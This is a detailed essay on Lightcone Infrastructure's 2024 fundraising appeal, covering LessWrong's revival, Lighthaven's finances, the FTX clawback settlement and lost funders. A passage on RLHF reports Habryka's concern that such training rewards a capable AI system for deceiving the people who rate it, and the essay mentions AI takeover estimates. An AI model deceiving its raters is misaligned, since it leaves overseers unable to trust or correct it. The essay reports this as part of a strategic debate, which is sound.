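# Oliver Habryka's 2024 Lightcone fundraising post and what it says about rationalist strategy

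## What is Lightcone, and what did the 2024 post ask for?

Lightcone Infrastructure is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, an online forum that carries much of the writing on rationality and the risks of advanced AI; the AI Alignment Forum, a narrower site for researchers; and Lighthaven, a campus of roughly 30,000 square feet for conferences and residencies. In late 2024 its head, Oliver Habryka, published a long appeal on LessWrong, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, asking readers for about $3M to keep these projects going for another year. He also reviewed the seven years since he took over the forum.

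### The communities around Lightcone

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, which the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members want to reason better, and from early on many of them also worried that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. They call a danger on that scale an existential risk, or x-risk. Effective altruism (EA) began with the question of which ways of doing good achieve the most for the money and time they take. Many effective altruists decided that reducing existential risk was one of them, and came to share the rationalists' worry about AI. AI safety is the field that works on this danger, and its technical core is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

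These circles are hard to separate in Berkeley. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace described the shared workspace they were closing there as a place for people working on "x-risk/EA/rationalist things". The blogger Scott Alexander mentioned in *Open Thread 282* (2023) that Lightcone's hotel hosted both alignment conferences and local meetups of his readers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) put $80,000 into rebuilding LessWrong in 2017 and then, as CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* explained, moved its own forum onto the LessWrong code. Habryka had also run the first EA Global, effective altruism's main conference.

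### From a dying forum to a campus

Habryka wrote in a funding application on the crowdfunding site Manifund that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012. By 2016, he says, the site was "basically dead", with old software, no dedicated moderators and about a quarter of its peak activity. Habryka decided in 2017 to write new software from scratch. Pace joined him full-time, and Matthew Graves helped part-time from MIRI, according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*. The open beta began on 20 September. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) set out a plan for a later vote on whether the new site would take over the old address. If the vote had failed, LessWrong would probably have become an archive, but the new site won. Habryka reports that by 2024 most measures of activity were four to five times their 2017 level,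 though many had peaked in 2023, when ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's public warnings brought a rush of visitors.

The AI Alignment Forum followed on 29 October 2018, replacing an older forum run by MIRI. At the time, newcomers to alignment learned the subject mostly by talking to a handful of researchers. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described a design meant to let specialists talk among themselves without excluding everyone else. Whatever members post on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. A writer whose work they promote often enough is recommended for membership. Near the Forum's third anniversary, *Welcome & FAQ!* reported that it had several hundred researchers, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

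From 2020 the team also wrote the S-Process, software for allocating grants, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly finances. Once or twice a year, a rotating set of "recommenders", usually people whose judgement Tallinn respects, evaluate the applications, and the software combines their evaluations into a division of the money. Other funders have used it too, including the Future of Life Institute and Lightcone's own Lightspeed Grants. Over $30M had passed through it by October 2021, and over $100M by the time of the fundraiser. Habryka, whose team built the software, gives as his best guess that it doubled the good done per dollar, and he is more confident of a gain of at least 20 to 30%. His footnote for these figures offers no evidence, only a joke about a proof too large for the margin.

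By then the name no longer fitted. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), Habryka recalls that everyone laughed when he told a meeting that LessWrong had to work out what the LessWrong team's top priority for LessWrong should be. He announced the new name that October. In physics, a light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from here and now could still reach, and Habryka likes it as a symbol of everything humanity might yet fill with flourishing life. The team's job had changed too, as Lightcone now took responsibility for how well the whole rationalist and AI safety community worked and meant to step in wherever some part was missing.

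Lightcone opened the Lightcone Offices in August 2021 to provide one missing part, a place to meet. Rent was about $70,000 a month, food and drink cost about $35,000 more, and some 500 to 600 people passed through. Lightcone closed the offices on 24 March 2023 because Habryka had come to doubt that growing the surrounding ecosystem was good for the world.

While the Offices were still open, Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, for $16.5M. Tallinn lent the money, according to Lightcone's reply to the question *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* A renovation that took about a year and cost another $6M turned the hotel into Lighthaven. By 2023 it was hosting Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, and groups from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The team had learned from the Offices that established researchers felt swamped whenever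 a programme for beginners was running, and that the beginners put them on a pedestal. A hotel with several buildings around a courtyard lets the two groups work separately and still run into each other.

### How LessWrong and Lighthaven feed each other

Habryka treats LessWrong, the forum, and Lighthaven, the hotel, as stages of one process. Most people, he writes, first meet these ideas in a popular LessWrong post, on Alexander's older blog Slate Star Codex, or in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. After three or four years of events, fellowships and conversations with friends, a few of them write something that advances the discussion. Lighthaven exists to host part of that activity. The new writers' posts then attract the next readers.

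Lighthaven's design follows from this. The campus is full of nooks that seat about eight at most, because Habryka wants conversations of two to six people and has seen hallway conversations at ordinary conferences grow past twenty. He also hopes some weekend guests will return for a fellowship of several weeks, then for months, then for years. He compares the flow of newcomers to a river and those who settle, six people at the end of 2024, to its shore.

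One good anecdote suggests the loop can work. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a widely read story about an AI takeover, at a Lightcone retreat, partly because people there said they had trouble picturing a very fast AI takeoff. But that was before Lighthaven opened. If readers take three or four years to become writers, a campus that began hosting in 2023 could hardly have produced one by late 2024. Habryka acknowledges this and expects to wait another two or three years before he can tell how well the loop works. He adds that if he saw no effect on LessWrong at all, something would have gone quite wrong.

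Habryka has hired about one person a year into the core team, which had seven people in 2024, not counting Lighthaven's cleaning and maintenance workers. He gives two reasons for keeping it small. First, Lightcone changes direction when its view of the world changes, and a small group that has worked together for years can do that faster than a large one. Second, he believes that most cognitive skill is general, so he would rather hire a strong generalist than the best specialist for a particular job, and he prefers software to staff for routine work. As evidence, he cites the renovation, a construction project managed by the people who had built the forum. Under its 2021 policy, Lightcone paid 30% less than industry would offer, with salaries starting at $150,000.

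This arrangement gives donors less choice. One reader thought LessWrong was immensely valuable but suspected that more features might make it worse, and asked in the comments whether people could donate to the forum and the campus separately. Habryka replied that there was no real way to separate them because the same staff move between projects. He guessed that 65% of their time in the coming year would go to LessWrong. He also disagreed about the features, arguing that the old LessWrong had declined even though its servers were kept running and its bugs fixed, partly because it wasn't adapted to the shift to mobile phones. Without steady development, he expected the new site to die slowly within three or four years. The reader was more optimistic after this reply.

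### The request

Habryka published the fundraising post on 30 November 2024, according to his LessWrong profile, which lists it as a 42-minute read. He starts with what LessWrong has achieved, then discusses Lighthaven and its economics. Next he explains why most of Lightcone's large funders could no longer fund it, mainly because the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and the foundation Good Ventures changed its policy. He then gives several estimates that he himself calls terrible, before turning to the plans, the rewards for donors and the fundraising targets.

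Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend around $3M over the next twelve months, against some $2M a year after that. The extra million came from the hotel. Lighthaven's loan carries $1M a year in interest, and Lightcone had negotiated to put off the payment due in November 2024 until March 2025, so two payments fell within one year. Habryka set a milestone for each million:

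- The first would probably cover the postponed interest and keep Lightcone running until May 2025.
- The second would carry it to the next interest payment, in November.
- The third would make that payment and see out the year.

Lightcone could do little to reduce this sum. In the comments, Habryka wrote that mortgage payments made up $2M of the $3M, and that missing them would mean something close to bankruptcy. Laying off all the specialised programmers and a third of the core team would have cut spending by only about a fifth.

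Habryka's plans were much less definite than his budget. He most wanted to build AI tools for research and writing into LessWrong. The site's administrators already had an editor in which a language model continues a half-written draft. When Habryka gets stuck, he generates five to ten continuations, takes what ideas he can from them and deletes the text. He also imagined AI tutors that would teach the ideas in a post. Authors would read the conversations to see where people go wrong, then correct the tutor.

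Another plan was a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre for open-ended work on humanity's long-term prospects. Habryka had suggested an "FHI of the West" in April 2024, when the institute closed. A lawsuit from the FTX estate then made Lightcone a poor host for it, but the suit had since been settled and he meant to return to the idea in small steps. He thought Lightspeed Grants could grow into a system for distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also wanted better reviewing of alignment research, with reviewers who sign their names and try to replicate results. He said he did not know what direct work on government policy would look like, though he thought Lightcone was better placed than most alignment groups to deal with the incoming Trump administration.

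Habryka warned that quite possibly none of these plans would be a main focus in the next year or two, so donors were backing the judgement of Lightcone's seven-person team. He dislikes describing plans when fundraising because donors hold on to the particular projects they read about.

### Two bold claims in an appeal for money

Near the top of the post, Habryka writes that he thinks no organisation has been more cost-effective than Lightcone at reducing existential risk from AI in the past five years. Strangely, in the next sentence he writes that he thinks the harms of Lightcone's "extended social cluster", the wider community it serves, are probably comparable in size to the benefits, "with unclear overall sign", so he cannot tell whether that community has made the world better or worse.

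The claims can both be true. Habryka reconciles them by saying that Lightcone caused a substantial fraction of the good that the AI safety field has done and also softened the community's harms. The softening presumably refers to work such as the 200-odd hours that he and Pace spent investigating the collapse of Leverage Research, another organisation in the same circles. But the argument also requires Lightcone's share in causing the harms to be small, and an organisation that calls itself the community's primary infrastructure provider cannot take that for granted. The post has no estimate of that share. Habryka says plainly that he lacks great confidence in the claim about Lightcone's good effects, and he mentions the softening of harms only in a parenthesis, without developing it.

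Habryka wrote the post to raise money he needed within months, and he offered donors T-shirts for $1,000, a plaque on a bench for $2,000 and, for an opening gift of $150,000, the renaming of a garden. That is no reason to distrust the bank balance or the payment dates, which would have been foolish to misstate to so many people who knew the organisation. The testimonials and the few mistakes he admits call for more caution, because he chose which to include. He admits neglecting all but his largest donors and, in a footnote, two years that were "worse than par". The post describes the Lightcone Offices as a year or two of "exploring" before the purchase of the hotel. A reader who knew Lightcone only from this post would think the offices were a successful trial run, and would not learn that Habryka had closed them because he feared his work was doing harm.

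## How did FTX and the loss of large funders change Lightcone?

Lightcone finished buying its Berkeley hotel on 4 November 2022. A week later the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been donating through the FTX Future Fund, one of Lightcone's three main funders. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka recalls that FTX had encouraged Lightcone "to expand aggressively", and he had planned the hotel with that in mind. He expected it to lose about $1M a year and meant to cover the loss with donations.

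### Who paid for the hotel

Tallinn's $20M mortgage covered the $16.5M purchase price and $3.5M of building work. Habryka puts the renovation at about $6M in the post and $7M to $8M in the comments. The higher figure seems to include $1.2M for a building next door, which accounts for most of the difference. Water and mould damage had raised the cost to roughly the 85th percentile of what he'd expected. About $3M of the money came from Tallinn's grant fund, SFF, and from Open Philanthropy, an organisation that advises on large charitable grants.

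None of this was FTX money, and Habryka has always insisted that FTX did not pay for Lighthaven. FTX did put up a $1M deposit for the purchase, which an escrow company held and was due to return when the sale closed. FTX's grants went mostly to the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka is right about where the payments went, but money is fungible, and a donor who covers a charity's running costs leaves it freer to spend other donors' money on a building.

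One donor said in the comments that buying the hotel had made sense only while the community expected FTX's support. Habryka partly disagreed. In hindsight, he thinks Lighthaven would have been worth buying without FTX, but he doubts that anyone would have had "remotely enough risk appetite" to fund it beforehand. He also thinks the purchase could easily have gone much worse.

Habryka roughly estimates that the move left Lightcone $2.5M worse off. By the end of 2024, Lightcone had spent about $3M of donations on renovating the campus and lost about $1.5M running it, while keeping the old offices open would have cost about $2M over the same period. This estimate assumes the property is worth $20M, exactly what Lightcone owed on it. Habryka concedes that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel would discard most of the improvements and might pay only $15M, which would increase the loss to $7.5M.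 Whether the move was worthwhile in hindsight would then depend heavily on whether the campus can cover its costs as a conference venue.

### The grants and the lawsuit

Lightcone was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for its reasoning workshops, so FTX's money went to CFAR. In comments on the EA Forum, Habryka put the grants at about $4M, all received in 2022. *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*, an article on the crypto news site Protos, uses figures from the court filings. It lists 14 wire transfers worth $2.9M, a $1.5M grant that FTX approved in October 2022, and the $1M deposit for the hotel. These add up to $5.4M, so some may overlap.

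When a company goes bankrupt, its estate gathers what is left for the creditors. It can also demand back money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. US bankruptcy law allows this for payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and every payment to Lightcone fell within roughly the last nine months of that period. A charity can lose such a case even if it did nothing wrong, and having already spent the money on good work is not a reliable defence.

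A commenter on the EA Forum asked Habryka why Lightcone didn't just give its FTX money back, pointing out that he had often written about the harm effective altruists might have done through FTX, and that the two Effective Ventures charities, which also received FTX money, had paid the estate as much as they received in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone had spent the money, or committed it in contracts, by the time the fraud came to light. After paying for the renovation in early 2023, Lightcone had no cash, and it stayed in the red until the third quarter. He had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy refused and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills. He says he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to.

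The unanswered letters are harder to excuse, because even though Lightcone had run out of money and couldn't repay the estate in early 2023, it could have written back to say so. Protos reported that, according to the filings, CFAR ignored the estate for months in 2023 and responded only after the estate filed a motion in October to obtain information. Habryka admits that he left some of the letters unanswered. Everyone he talked to had told him to find a lawyer first. He spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and as he remembers it, all of them advised him to wait, because the estate might not be able to settle yet and would use anything he said against him. He now calls following that advice "kind of a mistake". He also thinks "my lawyer told me so" is a bad excuse for immoral behaviour in general, though he doesn't feel very guilty in this case.

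Before the suit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka says the estate rejected this without a counter-offer. On 13 May 2024, FTX Trading, its sister firm Alameda Research and three related companies sued in the Delaware bankruptcy court. The public docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), classes the suit as one to recover fraudulent transfers, a term that describes the bankrupt company's actions and doesn't accuse the recipient of fraud. The defendants were CFAR, the FTX Foundation and two companies with Lightcone in their names. One of these, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., was a shell that Habryka had set up for future projects. He says it had never done more than hold $50 that he had paid into its bank account.

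The suit also covered the $1M deposit, which the estate treated as a loan that Lightcone had failed to repay. This exasperated Habryka. The escrow company had been about to return the money when FTX collapsed, and nobody at FTX's usual address responded. Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. The estate eventually collected the deposit from the title company.

Habryka thinks bankruptcy law treats charities badly on clawbacks. A 1998 act protects some donations by individuals, and he would have liked it to cover companies and foundations too. Another commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the act doesn't protect gifts from a donor who meant to defraud creditors. A generous exemption would also tempt the owners of a failing company to give its money to charities they liked. And the charity has at least had some use out of the money, while the victims have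 had none, which is the hardest point for Lightcone to answer. Habryka agreed that the policy question was tricky but said he couldn't discuss it much while the case was open.

### The settlement and who paid for it

By November 2024 the two sides had settled for $1.7M, more than twice Lightcone's first offer. Habryka describes this as giving back around half of what FTX gave, though it is closer to 43% of the $4M in grants. Legal fees came to another 15% of the grants, or about $600,000. Lightcone had already spent the grants, so it had to find some $2.3M of new money to cover the settlement and fees. Habryka also says he spent most of his energy over a year on the legal defence.

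Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7M, mostly as an advance on later grants. When SFF recommends money for Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay out half and withhold the rest until he has kept $1.29M, which would take about $2.6M in recommendations. He chose $1.29M because he thought it fairer than the full sum, so about $400,000 was in effect a gift. Lightcone avoided a debt that could have shut it down, but it now depended even more on one donor, who also held its mortgage.

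### Good Ventures and the recusals

Lightcone lost its second large funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), for a different reason. Most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Habryka writes that Good Ventures will no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. As he understands the policy, Open Philanthropy avoids grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation too much, and it can't use Good Ventures' money for a group that does almost any "rationality community building", even if that is a small part of the group's work and the rest would justify a grant. Habryka finds the policy's exact boundaries confusing but has no doubt that it excludes Lightcone.

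Habryka says that Open Philanthropy's staff had not turned against Lightcone. He thought most of those working on AI safety still considered LessWrong well worth funding. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, partly confirmed this. Rose praised the forum's record but said that Good Ventures left the area before Open Philanthropy reached a decision on further funding. He wasn't sure what it would have decided. So Habryka can fairly say that Lightcone did not lose this money by failing an evaluation, but not that it would have passed the next one.

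That left SFF, which has strict conflict-of-interest rules. Habryka and his colleagues are close to many of the people SFF tends to pick as recommenders, and historically about half of them have had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone. Lightcone gets less money because fewer recommenders can argue for it. Habryka had also spent 10 to 20% of his time over five years helping to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, so Lightcone had never applied to that fund or to its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund.

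Habryka estimates Lightcone's losses in what he calls an extremely rough calculation. Three funders had each supplied about a third of its money in 2022. Two of them, FTX and Open Philanthropy, were gone, and Tallinn was withholding half of the last third to recover the settlement, which left one sixth. The calculation leaves out the recusals because they were already reducing SFF's grants in 2022. It also doesn't show that the withholding is temporary and ends once Tallinn has recovered the $1.29M. Still, a sixth of the $8M a year that Lightcone spent at its height is about $1.3M, and it needed $3M.

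Individual donors replaced part of the lost funding. In 2023 the crypto entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1M each, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Habryka put in about $300,000 himself, mostly from crypto that had risen in value, and gave up his salary. When a commenter asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries, he replied that it had already done so, on average, for the past six to eight months. He didn't think this could last. His staff were now earning about a third of what industry would pay them, and he expected to lose some of them if it continued. Lightcone also began bargaining harder with groups that rented Lighthaven, though Habryka wasn't sure this had brought in more money.

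### Lighthaven's forecasts against its results

With the big funders gone, Lighthaven had to come much closer to paying for itself. Habryka published his old forecasts next to the 2024 results, along with a new forecast for 2025. In December 2025 he published that year's figures, so readers can compare them with his forecast.

| $ million | 2024, forecast in 2023 | 2024, result | 2025, forecast in 2023 | 2025, forecast in Nov 2024 | 2025, result |
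|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, staff and taxes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Habryka underestimated revenue in both years, as demand for the campus kept growing, but he underestimated costs by at least as much. In 2024, revenue and costs were each $0.8M higher than he had forecast, so the shortfall was exactly what he predicted. He expected costs to stay flat in 2025 because he saw many inefficiencies to cut and some one-off expenses that wouldn't recur. Instead, costs rose by $1M, so his forecast of breaking even failed.

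The forecast was not far off. The 2025 costs include about $300,000 of property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the exemption is granted, Lightcone will get the tax back and the year's shortfall will shrink to about $100,000. But the break-even forecast left out the core team's time on the campus, which one commenter estimated at about $490,000 a year.

Lightcone as a whole used $3.1M in donations in 2025, close to the roughly $3M Habryka had said it would need. Of this, $1.7M went to LessWrong and other projects, $0.4M covered Lighthaven's shortfall, and $1M paid the interest postponed from 2024. Some readers of the 2024 appeal had worried that most of their money would go to Lighthaven. Habryka told one of them that this was "backwards", and that LessWrong was the greater burden. He was right for a normal year, but in 2025 Lighthaven had two interest payments to make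 and took about 45% of the donations.

### Two appeals in two years

The 2024 appeal raised just over $2M from about 600 donors, enough to reach the first two of Habryka's three milestones, but Lightcone still had to find about $1M. It had planned, if necessary, to borrow against the building next door at a poor rate. It avoided this because SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave more money in mid-2025. Habryka had listed the EA Infrastructure Fund among the funders that could not support Lightcone, so his account of the funding landscape was a little too bleak. He didn't expect another grant from the fund because its leadership was changing.

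A donor who gave $500 in 2024 predicted that large donors would save Lightcone from bankruptcy and that it would then be stuck in "perpetual fundraising mode". That looked about right a year later, when Habryka appealed again in December 2025 with less than a month's money left. He asked for $2M to carry on as before and hoped for $3M. This fits his 2024 forecast that Lightcone's need would fall to about $2M a year once it had made the postponed payment. If he raised less than $1.4M, he expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a decent home for LessWrong's content, but didn't expect to want to run the site on a much smaller budget.

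The FTX settlement reduced what this appeal could raise. Lightcone had applied to SFF to add 25 cents to every dollar donors gave. Because Tallinn was still withholding half, SFF added 12.5 cents, up to $325,000.

By June 2026, donors had given $1,457,155 through the appeal's main donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025). That was about $57,000 above the shutdown threshold but well short of the page's $2M goal. The full total is probably higher, because Habryka had invited people with large amounts of crypto or unusual assets to contact him directly.

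Lightcone now has to persuade hundreds of donors every year, and each decides separately. One donor who gave $100,000 in 2024 gave nothing in 2025, unimpressed by most of the newer projects and unsure whether Lightcone should continue in its current form. A couple who gave to both appeals doubled their gift to $100,000. Lightcone's campus, Lighthaven, can lose customers in the same way. The training programme MATS booked it for five months of 2025 and brought in about $1.2M, more than a third of the campus's revenue, but was moving its summer programme to its own building. Habryka expected other bookings to pay more per day in the long run, but he forecast only $100,000 to $200,000 of extra revenue for 2026.

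Habryka has also become warier of large donors. In the discussion of the 2025 appeal, he wrote that he strongly regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy. He expected the next wave of money to come from employees of the AI labs, and feared they would pressure Lightcone by threatening to withdraw together if they disagreed with it. He wanted to cap their share of its funding, with 40% as his best guess, but made an exception for safety staff at DeepMind, whom he considered more independent.

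## What did Habryka say the community had got wrong?

In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka says little about the community's failures. He thinks its harms may be as large as the good it has done, but he doesn't spell out what they are. He was much more specific in the earlier *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, where he and Ben Pace published messages they had written to the people who worked there. Most date from January 2023, but Habryka's longest is from October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, so the collapse can't have been what first made him doubt his own work.

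### What the fundraising post admits

Habryka calls two years "worse than par" in a footnote to a passage about how easily a small team can absorb new conclusions and change direction, and the criticism applies only to that. He blames the FTX lawsuit and "a lot of soul searching post-FTX", but says these troubles are over. He doesn't say what the soul searching led him to believe.

He is more direct about donors, and blames his neglect of all but the largest on having been "too blinded by my scope-sensitivity". Scope sensitivity means caring about things in proportion to their size, which effective altruists value highly. Taken literally, it means giving a $1M donor a thousand times as much attention as a $1,000 donor. Habryka credits a series of essays by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant with showing him how this had led him astray.

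He also regrets how much community projects relied on large philanthropists, who gave "through long chains of deference" and had little direct evidence of the work. He would prefer that the people who use LessWrong and Lighthaven pay for them. This view was convenient once most of the large funders had gone, but it is also reasonable, since a regular user can judge the forum better than a foundation that relies on an adviser's opinion.

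In the comments, a reader asked what Habryka thought were the biggest mistakes he and Lightcone had made in the last two years or so. Another reader worried that the silence would make people think criticism was unwelcome. The reply was that critical and demanding questions were both in the spirit of the post, but demanding ones might take a while to answer. No one had answered the question when the fundraiser closed in January 2025. That's a pity, because those two years included the closure of the offices and the unanswered letters from the FTX estate.

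### Why Lightcone closed the offices

Lightcone had planned to move the offices into the hotel that became Lighthaven, but in January 2023 Habryka decided to close them instead. He explained that the offices were only worth running if the effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers around them were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If they were, the best thing to do was to help them grow and fix their faults. He had doubted for some time that they were on track, and FTX made him doubt it much more. He now thought the chance that he was doing harm was too high to justify helping everything around him grow "pretty indiscriminately".

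Habryka was describing a loss of confidence more than a final judgment. He said he respected many of the people in the offices, and he thought that in many possible futures, perhaps most, he would return to building the community with new conviction.

Pace agreed with the decision, but his main reason was different. He told commenters that for most of the time he had thought the offices were worth running, and that he wanted to leave because the team could do something better. Habryka, as Pace understood him, was asking whether the offices helped at all. The difference matters because a team can keep running a second-best project until a better one is ready, but should probably stop one that may be doing damage. Pace said money had little to do with the decision, and he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

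Some of Pace's reasons were practical. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a shared space to know how it was working, which was hard with two sites. Offices are also difficult to experiment with, because the host has mostly promised to provide desks and not interfere. Many trainees on the MATS programme, then called SERI MATS, had come for two and a half months, but Pace would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and invest in the best few. He had also hoped that members would push one another to do great things, and with some exceptions they hadn't. One sign he looked for was whether people made up songs, stories or in-jokes about the place.

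His other reasons concerned the people the offices attracted. He thought more and more of them were careerists who wanted well-paid jobs among nice nerds. One member told him they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer asking about research was interested in it or was working out how to get rewarded. One newcomer had come to look for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", both leading alignment researchers, but admitted knowing little about Yudkowsky.

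Pace blamed his own admissions policy for part of this. Lightcone admitted people whose work it respected, but also people in good standing with effective altruism, such as those with a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Over the previous year he had relied mostly on good standing, though he no longer believed it showed much about a person's ethics or ability.

Before announcing the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based in the offices and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of good effects he hadn't known about, and became more hopeful about building something similar in future. So the best evidence Lightcone collected about the offices was more favourable than its decision to close them suggests. But the members' liking for the offices couldn't show how their work affected everyone else, which was Habryka's question.

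### Did the community speed up dangerous AI?

Habryka's most serious charge was that effective altruists, rationalists and their ideas about alignment had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of the AI labs DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would feel better about a world where none of the three existed, though he was quite uncertain about this.

In his October 2022 message, Habryka described how warnings could have had this effect. As far as he could see, learning about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, had made people excited about AGI and keen to get there first, rather than more hesitant. People who worried about the danger had also done a large share of the work that brought AGI closer. He thought it more likely that thinking about AGI all day had made them better at building it than that they were just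 unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas and would have been good at AI research anyway.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which alignment researchers did much to develop. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. The result is a chatbot that is much more helpful and polite than a model trained only to continue text from the internet. Habryka had three objections:

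- RLHF makes a system look aligned before anyone knows whether it is, so people take the problem less seriously.
- It makes AI easier to sell, and the sales bring in money for building more powerful systems.
- It rewards a sufficiently capable system for deceiving the people who rate it.

He wrote this about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By January 2023 he guessed that research on RLHF had caused a huge increase in AI investment and perhaps an arms race between Microsoft and Google. Investment did increase, but how much of the increase to blame on alignment researchers depends on how long the companies would have taken to find RLHF, or something that worked as well, without them. Habryka presented his answer as a guess, and it would be hard to do much better.

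He was also worried about Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. He summarised its plan as building powerful AI to have "a seat at the table" when things became dangerous, and then being more careful than everyone else. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than he had been with FTX's leaders. If they turned out not to deserve that trust, the community would have added another competitor to the AI race.

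A commenter who ran a training effort in France asked why the community's part in founding OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, should count against what Lightcone was doing with its offices in 2023. Habryka replied that FTX had collapsed within the previous six months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at the centre of the race. He added that "a huge component" of what the offices did was to lead people to jobs at those companies. The commenter was surprised and asked why Lightcone hadn't turned such people away.

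Pace answered that Lightcone had set out to serve the whole effective altruism community and couldn't decide alone who belonged to it. He compared the offices to the recruitment department of a large company. Even if the department is well run and its staff are decent, they are still helping the chief executive if he is stealing money. I find the comparison persuasive about the labs, because people did move from the offices to the labs. It also means the objection about old harms fails, since the harm Habryka described was continuing.

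A different commenter argued that Habryka and Pace had done a great deal of good, because alignment was easier than they assumed. This commenter had lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, mainly because new training methods seemed to give models human values before they were capable enough to deceive anyone. Another reader objected that Lightcone's effect could still be bad even if alignment was easy.

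A third reader argued that whether Lightcone did good depends largely on how hard alignment is. Lightcone helped to bring people into the field, and some of them did useful safety work while others, or the same ones, made AI more powerful. If alignment is fairly easy, the safety work achieves enough to outweigh the faster progress, but if it is very hard, the safety work achieves little and the faster progress still leaves less time. In the comments on the 2024 post, Habryka put the chance of AI taking over at about 85 to 90%, so he was bound to judge his own work more harshly than someone who put it below 10%.

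### FTX and the community's honesty

Habryka thought FTX's fraud was unusual in scale but had ordinary causes. In his January message he described it as "not that far from par for the course" for a community that was often somewhat deceptive and that pursued aggressive plans based on naive consequentialism. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and a naive one works out the expected benefits of breaking a rule but forgets why the rule exists or how often such calculations go wrong. Habryka's complaint about FTX doesn't depend on how difficult alignment is.

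Pace gave commenters a more concrete account of how an office could contribute to another FTX. A clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics gets in because they have a good reputation among effective altruists. This person recruits other talented people there, who believe they'll be doing good, and then uses them for something corrupt. One reader doubted this, thinking that Sam Bankman-Fried had won his standing with money. Pace disagreed, saying that Bankman-Fried had been around the community for years, was a vegan with sophisticated views on ethics, and had convinced respected effective altruists to work with him and fund him. Pace expected that Lightcone would have given him a desk if he had asked for one five years earlier, when he was starting his trading firm Alameda, had the offices existed then.

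Pace's account is easier to accept than Habryka's. One fraud, however large, can show that the community's way of deciding whom to trust didn't work, but not that the whole community tends towards fraud. The community trusted people who were in good standing, and Lightcone had used the same test to decide who could have a desk.

Both men also thought the community rewarded the wrong people. Pace complained that resources went to FTX, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the public career of Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, while institutions whose principles he shared, such as FHI, MIRI and CFAR, had closed or gone without support. When a reader asked what was wrong with MacAskill, Habryka answered in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that he had seen about a dozen cases in which MacAskill had traded the community's health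 and something like intellectual integrity for popularity and prestige. He later added a note with some minor retractions.

### What he blamed himself for

Much of Habryka's October 2022 message concerns his own work. He worried that the Lightcone Offices, along with Constellation, another Berkeley workspace, had made the community's inner circles worse. He was better connected than almost anyone and still felt stressed about being left out of something important. He feared that by deciding who got a keycard, he had formalized a social ranking that had little to do with what he valued. He had also felt strong pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and he called giving in to it "probably a terrible mistake".

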